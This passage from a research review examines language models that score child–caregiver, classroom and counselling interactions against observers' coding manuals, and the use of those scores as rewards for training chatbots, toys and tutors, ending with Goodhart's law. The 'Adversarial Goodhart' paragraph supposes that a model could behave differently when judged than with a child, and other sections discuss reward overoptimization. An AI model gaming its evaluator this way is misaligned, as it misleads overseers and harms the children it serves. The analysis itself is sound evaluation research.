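Llama 2, an older language model from 2023, did better on instructional support, though with different recordings. In *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs*, Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch (2023) used speech recognition to transcribe toddler and preschool classes in the United States. They then had Llama 2 check each thing the teacher said for signs of good instruction listed in the CLASS manual. A statistical model added up these signs over 15 minutes and learned from human-scored sessions how much weight to give each one. Its scores correlated with human scores at up to 0.48, compared with up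 to 0.55 between two human observers.

These are the best results from several analyses, so typical performance was lower. Counting particular words worked almost as well as using Llama 2, and the best versions often combined the two. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch also describe an earlier attempt by Wang and Demszky, who gave GPT-3.5 whole transcripts of maths lessons and asked it to score them. On the instructional dimension, the correlation between its scores and the experts' scores was between −0.05 and 0.07.

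How a team divides the task may therefore matter as much as how powerful the model is. Adding up hundreds of small judgements lets many of the errors cancel out, whereas one wrong answer in the BOSCC tree leads to the wrong score. Fitting the weights to human scores also makes the software's scores reflect what observers in that setting care about. But this requires human-scored sessions, and the weights may not suit another product or country.

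Fong and colleagues mention a 2026 pilot in Chinese preschools in which several language-model agents transcribed and scored classes 18 times as efficiently as human observers. The agents only had to decide whether each listed behaviour was present, which is simpler than giving a score out of seven.

Automated coders can score the same lesson differently each time, and their scores can differ from those of human experts. *Validating AI-generated classroom observations* (2026) compared eight models with certified experts on 12 videos of primary school lessons, using TEACH, the World Bank's observation manual. Each model scored every element of every video ten times, for a total of 8,618 ratings. No model was consistently reliable across the manual, and agreement with the experts was moderate at best. The models with the most stable scores were not necessarily the most accurate. The models'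 explanations suggest that they gave more weight to explicit verbal cues than to context. This could be a bigger problem in training than in evaluation, because an AI tutor trained on these scores might learn to produce the cues.

### Spotting a behaviour and judging it

Shi and Choo (2025), in *Towards Aligning Multimodal LLMs with Human Experts*, separated a model's observations from its judgments of them. They studied joint attention, in which a child and an adult focus together on the same thing. Three speech-language therapists in Singapore watched 25 YouTube videos of parents and children and rated the joint attention as strong, moderate or poor. The researchers divided the videos into 638 five-second segments. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can process video, then described what each person was looking at, doing and saying.

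Its descriptions were right 88 per cent of the time for actions, 87 per cent for speech and 86 per cent for gaze, and all three were right in 81 per cent of segments. It sometimes misidentified the speaker, for example when a parent imitated a baby's babbling.

A second model, GPT-4.1, then read the descriptions and judged the joint attention. With instructions alone, it barely agreed with the therapists' majority verdict (a kappa of 0.10). With many scored examples from the other videos, kappa rose to 0.26 and accuracy to 64 per cent. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with the therapists more often than chance would predict, but answering "moderate" every time would have been more accurate, at 76 per cent of segments. People had corrected the descriptions before GPT-4.1 read them, so a fully automatic system would probably do worse.

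The therapists hardly agreed with one another either, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. In one segment, a child playing with a toy aeroplane said he wanted to fly to the Bahamas but didn't look at his parent. One therapist rated this strong because he was clearly communicating, another rated it moderate, and the third rated it poor because there was no eye contact. GPT-4.1 may therefore have scored low partly because it had no consistent standard to match. The therapists worked from their own experience without a shared manual, and their disagreement shows why developmental researchers spend so long training coders.

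Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *GazeCoT* that helping models read gaze better also improves their social understanding on benchmarks. Better gaze reading might help with the therapist who relied on eye contact, but it won't settle whether eye contact should be given so much weight.

Automated scores for children's speech show a similar contrast. Chun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score turns from American and Canadian transcripts of children aged two to ten. On their Expansion scale, which is fairly concrete, a single word gets 1, a single clause 4 and a causal link 7. Their Independence scale requires more interpretation because it measures how far a child steers the conversation. The model's average error was 0.95 points for Expansion and 1.12 for Independence.

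The model's average error is hard to interpret without knowing how far off a simple guess would be. Within each kind of adult prompt, the model's Independence scores had standard deviations between 1.2 and 1.9. If the experts' scores were spread similarly, always guessing the average would give an error of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 points, close to the model's. For Expansion, the same guess would be off by about 1.4 to 2.0 points, clearly more than the model was. The evidence for automated scoring is therefore stronger for Expansion, the scale that length affects most.

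Kalil and colleagues describe the same pattern across early research on parents and children. Language models are fairly good at identifying features such as question types and varied vocabulary, but less reliable at identifying warmth and scaffolding. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can also change the scores considerably.

*Using LLMs to Identify Indicators of Persistence from Students' Dialogues* looked for signs of persistence in students' conversations with a teaching agent. Coding clearly defined qualities needed settings that make a model give the same answer every time, while coding somewhat looser ones benefited from more randomness. A developer who adjusts the wording and settings to match human coders should therefore test the final version on conversations that weren't used to make those adjustments.

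### Training a model on clinicians' scores

Instructions and a few examples may not be enough to teach a model to apply a coding manual. In *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026) instead trained Gemini 2.5 Pro further on 400 home videos, typically about a minute and a half long. Clinicians had rated each video on 30 features of the child's behaviour, such as imitation, eye contact and quality of play.

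The team tested the trained model on 99 other children, 49 of them autistic. Its average weighted kappa with the clinicians rose from 0.40 to 0.56, and agreement improved on 27 of the 28 features they could compare. The team calculated kappa separately for each feature before averaging, which avoids the pooling problem in the Hong Kong study. The average is still slightly below 0.60, which researchers often treat as the threshold for substantial agreement. Agreement was highest on expressive language (0.78), and joint attention was among the features that improved most.

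Training also reduced the share of items that the model wrongly left unscored, from about 14 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent in a separate set of validation videos. Clinicians could mark a behaviour as impossible to observe in a short clip. A toy's developer would need a similar option, because a coder can't judge how a toy comforts a child who was never upset.

This is the most encouraging of the studies for automation, but it scored children's behaviour, as the BOSCC does, rather than how well an adult responded to it. A developer would need trained coders to score a comparable set of interactions for sensitivity or quality of feedback, and could afford to have four hundred videos scored.

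All these results come from small models or from models that stronger ones have since surpassed. Newer models may judge better and can work directly from video, so the low correlations from 2025 aren't an upper limit for automated coding. But even a better model can't recover what a transcript leaves out, or agree closely with coders who disagree with one another.

### Text chats and talking toys

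Some of these difficulties disappear when people type to a chatbot. The conversation is already text, so nothing is lost in transcription, and the log shows who wrote each message. A human coder would also work from the same text as the software. Transcript-based scoring might therefore work better for a text chatbot than for a kindergarten, though classroom studies can't show how much better.

The developer of a talking toy has an exact record of the toy's words and knows when it was speaking, so only the child's side needs speech recognition. But young children mumble, trail off and talk to other people in the room. If the software misses "I'm sad", as the toy in the Cambridge study did, an automated coder using the same transcript won't detect the toy's mistake. Using different speech-recognition software for the scoring would help, as would having people check a sample of transcripts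 against the audio.

Even a perfect text log leaves out things that a human or automated coder would need to know, such as whether a teenager is crying as she types.

### Agreement with coders and prediction of outcomes

Software that copies human coders perfectly will also copy their mistakes, so its scores will predict children's outcomes no better than the human scores do. If it copies them imperfectly, its scores will probably predict outcomes less well. Suppose human scores for sensitivity correlate with children's language at 0.26, as in the umbrella review, and software scores correlate with the human scores at 0.4. If the software picks up nothing else related to language, its scores will correlate with language at about 0.10 (0.26 × 0.4).

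The software might also do better than this, because it may avoid the random errors that tired or distracted coders make and can process more of the conversation. Kalil and colleagues cite work by Jang and colleagues in which algorithms found features of parent–child talk that predict children's grammar better than traditional counts do. Finding out whether automated scores do as well requires testing them directly against outcomes.

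Honarmand and colleagues did a test of this kind. They fed the model's 30 scores, and separately the clinicians' scores, into a statistical classifier that estimates whether a child is autistic. With the model's scores, the classifier had an AUC of 0.86 and was right about 77 per cent of the children. Its results with the clinicians' scores were not significantly different, though with only 99 children the test could have missed a moderate difference. The test suggests that a model can disagree with clinicians on quite a few single items and still be about as useful for predicting a diagnosis. It did not examine how the children developed later.

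Chun and colleagues used their scores to predict children's ages. The best version was off by about 1.04 years on average, compared with 1.40 years for the best traditional measure. This shows that the scores capture something that changes as children grow, but not that a child who scores higher than others of the same age is having better conversations or will learn more from them. None of the classroom studies tested whether automated scores predict what children learn.

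### Children whom the software may misread

Kalil and colleagues point out that language models learned mostly from formal written English, which differs from the fragmented, informal talk of families at home. The difference will be larger for some families than for others. If speech recognition makes more mistakes with a child's dialect or stammer, the child's turns will look less coherent. A tutor that answers the child well may get a low score because its replies don't seem to fit.

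Evidence on whether automated coding adds bias is limited, but some of it is encouraging. In *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT label what people said while solving problems together in three kinds of task. Its labels were as consistent across gender and racial or ethnic groups as those of human raters. This is evidence against the fear that automation always adds bias, but ChatGPT and the human raters could still share a bias.

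Prescott and colleagues found no consistent differences in accuracy between autistic children, children with other developmental delays and typically developing children, but with only seven autistic children, they could easily have missed a difference. Honarmand and colleagues tested 21 children from Bangladesh, but the published results combine them with the other children, so it's unclear whether the model worked equally well for them.

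Cultural differences are a particular problem for software that works from transcripts. The mother in Johannesburg responded to her son without speaking, so a transcript would be almost empty and would omit everything she did well.

Before relying on automated scores, a company should have people code a few hundred conversations from each large group of users and compare the size and direction of the software's errors across groups. If the software scores one group's conversations half a point too low, a version of the product that is popular with that group will look worse than it is. The coders should also come from a range of backgrounds, or they may all make the same mistake as the software.

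### Consent and privacy

Automated scoring makes it cheap to score every conversation a child has, which gives companies a reason to keep all the recordings. The Hong Kong researchers got written consent from teachers and families, didn't film children in the washroom, and later edited out anyone who had been filmed without consent. A toy in a family's living room will pick up siblings, visiting friends and arguments in the next room. If it sends speech to a server as it listens, their speech will have left the home before anyone can edit the recording.

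Using publicly available videos also raises a problem of consent. Honarmand and colleagues obtained parents' consent for the videos they collected in the United States and Bangladesh, but about a third of their collection came from YouTube, as did all the videos in the joint-attention study. Parents who post a clip of their toddler have agreed to let people watch it, but they may not have expected software to rate the child for signs of autism.

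Developers can reduce the risk by processing recordings locally. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch designed their system so that a school could in principle run it on its own computer, and the models in the BOSCC study are small enough for a research group to run on its own machines. The strongest models, however, usually run on their makers' servers. Honarmand and colleagues used a secure cloud service for health data. They warn that the company behind a closed model can change the model without telling anyone, which could have much the same effect as coder drift.

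The scores may also hurt families. In *More Than 1v1*, Shi and Choo (2026) showed automated analyses of home videos to three speech-language therapists, who worried that parents would feel judged by a label such as "Poor". The researchers then gave five families a gentler version with suggestions instead of labels, which some parents found accurate but "textbook-like". Shi and Choo also warn that parents may trust timelines and scores too much, and ask who would be liable if an error changed how a parent treats a child. A developer who only wants to compare two versions of a toy can avoid much of this by scoring a sample of recordings from consenting families, deleting the recordings afterwards and never attaching a score to a particular child.

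## Coded scores as evaluations and as rewards

A coded score can be used in ways that range from describing a product to training it. Each use in the table puts more pressure on the score than the one above it, so the measure has to meet a higher standard.

| Use | What the score decides | What the measure needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research audit | Nothing about the product, only how people describe it | Coders who agree, and evidence of what the scores mean |
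| Comparison of models | Which of two versions is better | Errors that affect both versions equally |
| Condition for release | Whether a version is good enough | A meaningful pass mark, and enough difficult cases to reveal rare faults |
| Monitoring after release | When to step in | Scores that stay stable for months and work on ordinary conversations |
| One term in a reward | Part of what the system learns | A score for every reply that can separate replies of similar quality |
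| Sole reward | Everything the system learns in that stage of training | Criteria that leave out nothing important |

Monitoring ranks below release because it is continuous, so a developer who keeps changing the product until the alarms stop gradually fits it to the score.

### Audits by trained coders

The most thorough audits of chatbots by trained coders come from motivational interviewing, the counselling style whose manual Chen and colleagues adapted for training. In *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), 16 people each talked once with a GPT-4 chatbot about becoming more active. Six experienced coders then scored the transcripts with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, with three independent codings of each transcript. Agreement between coders, measured by intraclass correlation, averaged 0.79 but ranged from 0.44 to 0.98.

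Jörke and colleagues report that 93 per cent of the codes were for behaviour that was consistent with the method or neutral. The other 6.7 per cent were for behaviour that conflicts with it, such as persuading people without their permission. Giving information, which counts as neutral, made up 31 per cent of all codes, so only about 62 per cent were for behaviour that the method recommends.

Participants rated the chatbot highly, giving it an average of 4.8 out of 5 for making them feel supported and 4.5 for empathy. The coders were less impressed, and one compared the chatbot's scores to those of human counsellors in training. When people said something in favour of changing, the chatbot tended to reply with encouragement or advice instead of helping them explore their reasons. The coders had noticed a weakness that hardly showed in the users' ratings, which is what the proposal is meant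 to achieve. But the study didn't follow the participants afterwards, so it can't show whether the coders or the users were better judges of what would get people exercising.

Coding whole conversations can also lead to a less favourable assessment than judging replies one at a time. *New Doc on the Block*, a review of AI systems that do motivational interviewing, describes a study in which 88 per cent of AI-written reflections (restatements of what the client means) met the experts' criteria. Jörke and colleagues' coders also found some good reflections, but thought the chatbot used them too rarely.

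An audit is more informative if it also measures an outcome. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) reports a study of real smokers recruited online. It combines automated coding of their chatbot conversations with their own ratings of their readiness to quit before the conversation, just after it and a week later. Being ready to quit is not the same as quitting, but this design can test whether conversations that score higher help people more. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* compares an AI agent with a newly trained human coach and an older scripted chatbot. In this study, 18 adults role-played sessions with all three, and an expert coded the sessions.

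Developers can also use codes to find out what to fix. In *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) identified 17 counselling behaviours related to how users perceived quality, and used them to write better instructions for GPT-4. Inappropriate advice fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Despite the title, GPT-4 remained slightly worse than the therapists overall.

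### Comparing two models

The number of conversations needed to compare two models depends on how much scores vary and how small a difference matters:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of conversations per model, σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the difference to detect. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of δ. If σ is one point, detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1², or about 1,570 conversations per model. Detecting a difference of half a point takes 63.

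Coding the 3,140 conversations in the first example would take about 1,570 hours at half an hour each. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. If each child has five conversations and scores from the same child correlate at 0.3, the developer needs 2.2 times as many conversations, or about 3,450 per model.

Giving both models the same material reduces the number. Jörke and colleagues wrote 160 partial conversations and had their chatbot and ordinary GPT-4 each produce the next reply. A coder who didn't know which system had written which reply found the chatbot more consistent with the method. This works well for single replies, but two toys can't have the same full conversation with a child, because the child's second remark depends on the toy's first reply.

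More data won't remove a judge's bias toward one model's style. Suppose model B is really 0.1 points better than model A, but the judge scores A 0.15 points too high because its style is chattier. On average, A will appear 0.05 points ahead. With 1,570 conversations per model, that lead is small enough that it could be due to chance. With 100,000, it is about eleven times its standard error, so the developer will wrongly be almost certain that A is better.

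Such preferences are well documented in language models that act as judges. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that these judges favour their own writing and longer answers, and that the order of the answers affects their judgments. Using a judge from another model family, randomizing the order and hiding the models' names all help, but none hides a model's style. A developer could ask trained coders to score some conversations from both models, then use those scores to check whether the judge errs in A's favour.

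### Deciding whether to release

A pass mark is harder to justify than a comparison, because it depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested an emotional-support model on simulated users with three different judges. Its success rate was 72, 88 or 30 per cent, depending on the judge, but all three ranked it above the older systems. If a company had required a success rate of 60 per cent, the model would have passed with the first two judges and failed with the third.

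An average can also miss rare faults. If one conversation in a thousand goes badly wrong, a random sample of 1,570 conversations has a 21 per cent chance of including no such conversation. A developer therefore has to test difficult situations on purpose, as child-safety benchmarks do.

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model avoids harm. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) describes MinorBench as focusing on risky content and refusals, and Safe-Child-LLM as using adversarial prompts to test whether models refuse properly. Others cover grooming, manipulation and emotional dependency. A toy could pass all these tests and still be a poor companion for a child doing a puzzle, because a reply can be polite and safe but ignore what the child said.

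Arif and colleagues' own benchmark, KIDBench, has 500 basic questions of the kind that children aged 7 to 11 ask. A language model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on six scales, including emotional support and whether the language suits the child's age. When nothing showed that a child was asking, 83.8 per cent of answers to questions about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. These answers might have passed a test for harmful content alone. In about a quarter of 65 answers to questions where a parent or relative might be causing the harm, the child was told to go to a family member without ruling out the person responsible.

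KIDBench scores one reply at a time, even in its longer simulated conversations, so it doesn't measure whether a system follows a child's lead or reduces its help over time. Its scores also cluster near the top when the model has the child's age, with the best model averaging 4.98 out of 5. This leaves almost no room to recognize a better model, so KIDBench is more useful for catching bad answers than for choosing between good systems.

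Arif and colleagues used the judge for training as well as evaluation. They revised answers using its feedback, then trained a model on the revised answers. Their criteria draw on developmental psychology but don't come from an observers' manual. The children in their longer conversations were simulated.

After release, the developer has to score ordinary conversations, in which children mumble, change the subject and leave halfway through. The mix of users also changes. If a toy becomes popular with three-year-olds, its average score may fall even though its replies to five-year-olds are as good as before, so the developer should track each age group separately. The developer should also sample more than the opening minutes, because Jörke and colleagues' chatbot departed from the method mostly late in the conversation, when it switched from asking questions to giving advice.

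### Turning a manual into a reward

Training needs a number for each reply. A common way to get one from written criteria is to score each criterion separately and add up the results:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the judge's score for the reply on one criterion, here from 0 to 1, and each w is that criterion's weight. Huang, Han and colleagues use a reward of this form with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Coding manuals also describe faults, which a developer could include with negative weights.

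Suppose a developer scores a talking toy on three criteria from a manual. Answering the child's signal and giving help that leaves her something to work out each have a weight of 0.5, and intrusiveness, which here means taking over the task, has a weight of −0.5. The girl with the farmyard puzzle says that a piece won't go in.

| Possible reply | Answers her signal | Leaves her something to work out | Takes over | Reward |
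| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "What can you see on the piece?" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "It's the cow's tail. Put it there." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Hmm." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the best reply the highest score but scores taking over and ignoring her equally. If the weight on intrusiveness were −0.3, taking over would score 0.2, which is higher than "Hmm", and at −0.7 it would score −0.2, which is lower. The weight therefore determines which of the two mistakes a toy will make when it can't find a good reply. The manuals don't supply this weight, because they explain how to recognize intrusiveness but not how much of it a good question makes up for.

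Intrusiveness would work very badly as the only criterion, because no reply could score better than silence. Chen and colleagues' counsellor had a milder version of this problem, becoming less persistent when trained against confrontation. Because one user may welcome a reply that another finds too forward, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, have a language model infer the user's preferences before judging empathy.

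The weights may also misrepresent how much each criterion influences training. According to *PEARL* (2026), a paper on training tutors, the criteria whose scores vary most can dominate training when scores are simply averaged. If two criteria have equal weights but standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1, the first contributes 16 times as much variance to the reward. A developer who wants them to count equally would first need to rescale their scores to the same standard deviation.

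A global rating fits this formula badly. It doesn't show which replies contributed to it, and dividing it equally among forty replies would reward the worst as much as the best. It also isn't a sum of separate behaviours, because the rater has to judge how much an occasional lapse matters. A developer could ask for a global rating of each reply instead, but the descriptions were written for longer episodes, and coders may not agree on how to apply them to one sentence. When three people with counselling training scored single replies for Chen and colleagues, their average weighted kappa was 0.42 for respecting the client's position and only 0.13 for keeping to the goal.

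Clearer instructions can help automated judges agree. Chen and colleagues' judges also disagreed at first about whether a reply kept the goal in view. Requiring the judge to quote the words that kept it in view raised kappa between two judges from 0.33 to 0.60. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, but a person can more easily check a criterion tied to particular words.

### Counsellors trained on codes

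In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a health coach on branching conversations, whereas Chen and colleagues trained on single replies. They took three global scales from the motivational interviewing manual, covering empathy, encouraging a client's own arguments for change, and softening arguments against change. For every turn, a language model identified the client's state, such as ambivalent or upset, labelled each of the coach's sentences as one of 17 kinds, and then scored the turn from 1 to 5 on each scale. Eight of the 17 kinds were faults, such as unsolicited advice.

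To give a reply credit for what it led to, the team added the discounted average value of the turns that followed:

Q = r + γ × (average Q of the next turns)

In this formula, r is the reply's own score and γ sets the weight given to later turns. A plain question might score only a 3 but lead the client to open up, which gives the coach a chance to score well later.

Long and colleagues calculated Q separately for each scale and didn't add the three together, because they knew of no principled basis in the clinical literature for weighting them. They trained the coach on a pair of replies only if one was at least as good as the other on every scale and better on at least one. A reply with values of 4, 4 and 3 would be preferred to one with 4, 3 and 3, but a pair with values of 5, 3, 4 and 4, 4, 4 would be left out. This rule avoids arbitrary weights but discards pairs on which the scales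 conflict. They used direct preference optimization, as did Chen and colleagues. The preferences came entirely from the coded scales, so this study comes closest to using a coding manual as the sole reward.

The trained coach averaged 4.24 across the three scales, against 3.99 for GPT-5.5 with the scoring rules in its instructions. Average ratings alone do not show how much the two systems differed in faults. With a simulated client who resisted advice, the trained coach averaged 3.88 and GPT-5.5 averaged 3.79, but faults made up 0.7 per cent of the trained coach's sentences and 25.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's.

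All the clients were simulated, and the same judging procedure produced both the training signal and these results. The coach may therefore have learned, in part, to give replies that this procedure scores highly. A motivational interviewing practitioner, working blind, agreed with the judge on 62 of 80 pairs of replies. These pairs were among those with the largest differences in score, so agreement on typical pairs was probably lower. Agreement also fell from 18 of 20 pairs in the third round of training to 15 of 20 in the twelfth, which Long and colleagues attribute to the competing replies becoming more alike.

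Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MIThinker*, used reinforcement learning in the stricter sense, but their reward didn't include the manual's scores. They trained a small model to write private notes about the client and the best strategy, which a larger model then used to reply. The reward was the sum of three parts:

- 1 point if the notes followed the required format
- the share of six labels, for the strategy and the client's state of mind, that matched reference notes written by another language model
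- a score between 0 and 1 from a general reward model for sound reasoning

Yang and colleagues used the manual only for evaluation, with GPT-4o as the scorer. When GPT-4o also wrote the replies, reinforcement learning raised the score for encouraging arguments for change from 3.09 to 3.14 out of 5. Human counsellors scored 3.95 in good sessions and 2.03 in poor ones. The system's 3.14 is only a little more than halfway from the poor sessions' score to the good sessions' score, though Yang and colleagues call their system's scores comparable to those in the good sessions. The human sessions were staged demonstrations, and the system's clients were simulated.

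Neither project has shown that training on or around the manual helps a real client. But there are good reasons to start with simulations. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* that recruiting people is slow and expensive, and may expose them to an unqualified counsellor. They also argue that summary scores, such as the ratio of reflections to questions, miss whether the counsellor did the right thing at the right time. Their simulated client therefore reveals its motives and worries in stages, and refuses to continue if the counsellor keeps pushing for commitment too early. This tests timing better than counting behaviours does, though it builds in its designers' view of how clients respond.

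### Rewards for empathy

Huang, Han and colleagues' work on emotional support also focuses mainly on timing. The three dimensions of their reward are understanding the user's situation, acknowledging feelings and helping the user move forward. A separate model reads the conversation before each reply and sets the dimensions' weights and the detailed criteria. On average, acknowledging feelings had the most weight early on, and understanding overtook it at about the eighth turn.

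The team trained this criteria-writing model on 1,500 examples and then on 2,800 pairs of replies for which people had chosen the better one. In a test on pairs not used in training, the model's criteria gave the reply people preferred a higher score 59 per cent of the time, gave it a lower score 29 per cent of the time and produced a tie in the remaining cases. This is better than guessing, but the criteria are still far from a reliable measure of what people want.

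Changing the criteria greatly raised the score on one benchmark with simulated users. The full system scored 91 out of 100, compared with 64 when the three dimensions always had equal weights and 42 when the detailed criteria stayed the same. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology compared replies from this model and two earlier ones, and chose the new model's 51.5 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. They were judging replies to other people's conversations, so their choices don't measure whether those people felt better a week later.

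Flexible criteria suit caregiving because, for Ainsworth too, a fitting response depends on the moment. A toy should offer a hint when a child is stuck and stop when she pushes the puzzle away. But a reward that changes at every turn is harder to audit, and its scores are harder to compare between versions. A developer could let the reward's weights vary during training and evaluate the result with a fixed coding manual.

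Other rewards for companions measure something further from the quality of care. RLVER, which Huang, Han and colleagues used as a starting point, bases its reward on a simulated user's emotions, which is closer to approval than to an observer's judgement. Zhang, Sun and colleagues combine a reward for empathy with one for sounding human, based on whether a judge can tell a reply from a person's. The reward for sounding human would be a poor choice for a child's toy, because some parents want a chatbot to remind children that it isn't human.

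### Rewards for tutors

Tutors have an advantage over companions because a developer can check whether the student solves the problem. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) combines this outcome with a judgement of the teaching:

r = solve rate − λ if any judge rejects the teaching

The solve rate is the share of attempts in which a simulated student gets the right answer after the lesson, and λ is the size of the penalty. Several language models act as judges, so the tutor can't simply learn one model's biases. Suppose a tutor that gives away the answer achieves a solve rate of 1, while one that teaches properly achieves 0.6. A penalty of 0.3 reduces the first tutor's reward to 0.7, which is still higher than 0.6, but a penalty of 0.5 reduces it to 0.5. In a stricter version, a rejected lesson gets a fixed negative reward whatever the solve rate.

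A developer of a children's toy could treat intrusiveness the same way, requiring that a reply not be intrusive before anything else counts. This would work only if the judge recognized intrusiveness reliably, since every false alarm would penalize a good reply.

The training signals that *PEARL* lists for other tutors include student outcomes, correctness, helpfulness, personalization and creativity. None of them comes from an established observers' manual such as CLASS. Good scores for teaching don't guarantee learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field, therefore records separately whether researchers trained a system specifically for tutoring, evaluated its teaching and measured what its users achieved. It lists a 2025 study by Nam and colleagues as doing all three, but many studies evaluate the teaching without measuring what users achieved.

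The solve rate above comes from a simulated student who has just discussed the same problem, so it provides little evidence of what a child would remember. To test the proposal with a tutor, a developer could replace the judges' verdict with a score on the CLASS scale for quality of feedback, train one tutor with that score in its reward and another without it, and give real children new problems a week after tutoring. The children's results would be kept out of the reward so that the developer could use them to check whether the coded score had helped.

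## Goodhart's law: what optimization would do to coded scores

Rewarding a tutor during training for its score on the CLASS scale for quality of feedback would almost certainly raise that score, but its pupils would benefit only if their learning rose too. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that learning would rise, because a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people or systems optimize for it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that people have more reason to corrupt social statistics when important decisions depend on them.

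*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that break the link between a measure and its goal, which the law itself doesn't explain. These mechanisms often occur together.

### Four ways to break the link

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. If a judge's score is the true quality of a reply plus random noise, the highest-scoring replies will tend to be good ones whose scores were also raised by noise, perhaps because their wording happened to resemble an example in the manual. The top-scoring reply will be worse than its score suggests, though still better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this.

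Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes behaviour outside the range that researchers have studied. Parents on film occasionally tell a child that her feelings make sense, and coders reasonably count this as warmth. A chatbot trained on warmth might do it in every reply, even when a child is furious that her brother won't give her his own toy. Hardly any parent does that, so studies of parents can't show how it affects a child. The link between validation and benefit may weaken gradually or change abruptly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change in behaviour is sharp.

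Causal Goodhart happens when a developer raises a sign of quality without raising what normally causes that sign. An uncle who is interested in his niece's puzzle asks her questions and watches closely enough to help at the right moment. His interest causes both, so his questions are a fair sign of good help. A toy trained to ask more questions doesn't gain that close attention, and may ask what colour the cow is while the child is trying to concentrate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better only because informative answers happen to be long, rewarding length will produce longer answers that are no better.

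Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose aims differ from those of the people who set the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. A product team that needs a good score before it can release a toy might send coders only the conversations likely to score well. A language model could also be the adversary, if it behaved differently with a judge than with a child. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for such strategies but expected that later models might manage them, and models have become far more capable since then.

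### The best of 100 replies

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 replies to a child and sends the one with the highest coded score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the outcome also follows a normal distribution and has a correlation of r with the score, then:

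expected gain in the outcome = r × gain in the score

With the correlation of 0.25 between sensitivity and attachment, the expected gain is 0.25 × 2.51, or about 0.63 of a standard deviation. If software does the scoring, the correlation drops to about 0.10 and the expected gain to about 0.26, assuming that the software agrees with human codes as well as GPT-5 did on emotional support (0.41) and that its errors are independent of the outcome.

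| What picks the reply | Correlation with the outcome | Gain from the best of 4 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A perfect measure | 1 | 1.03 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| Human codes | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Software that imitates human codes | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

These figures describe a best case, in which selection looks very worthwhile. A gain of 0.63 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 74th, and drafting more replies would always help.

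The correlation of 0.25 comes from comparing caregivers, who may differ in how they treat a child over thousands of hours. A hundred drafts from one chatbot probably differ much less, and a single reply's score may predict very little. Part of the correlation may also come from genes or family circumstances, which a better reply can't change. The 0.41 comes from CLASS, a different manual from those used to get the 0.25.

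Assuming normal errors is just as generous, because it makes very large errors by the judge extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of heavy optimization depends on how common such errors are, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing is merely useless and strong when it does harm.

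A single flaw in the judge is enough to produce either result. Suppose that 2 per cent of drafts contain a stock phrase, such as "You're such a good thinker", which adds four standard deviations to the score and does nothing for the child. With four drafts, the phrase seldom appears, and selection by human codes gains about 0.24. With 100 drafts, a reply containing the phrase is chosen about 84 per cent of the time, and the gain is about 0.23, so the extra 96 drafts bring no improvement. If the phrase also sets the child back by half a standard deviation, choosing from four drafts still gains about 0.20, but choosing from 100 loses about 0.19.

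### Training on written criteria

Reinforcement learning can put much more optimization pressure on a score than choosing among drafts. Three studies from 2026 show how it can affect scores that a language model gives against written criteria. None of them involves children or a developmental coding manual. They mostly use questions about medicine and science, each with its own checklist. The reward is a weighted sum of the criteria that an answer meets, as in the formula for the talking toy.

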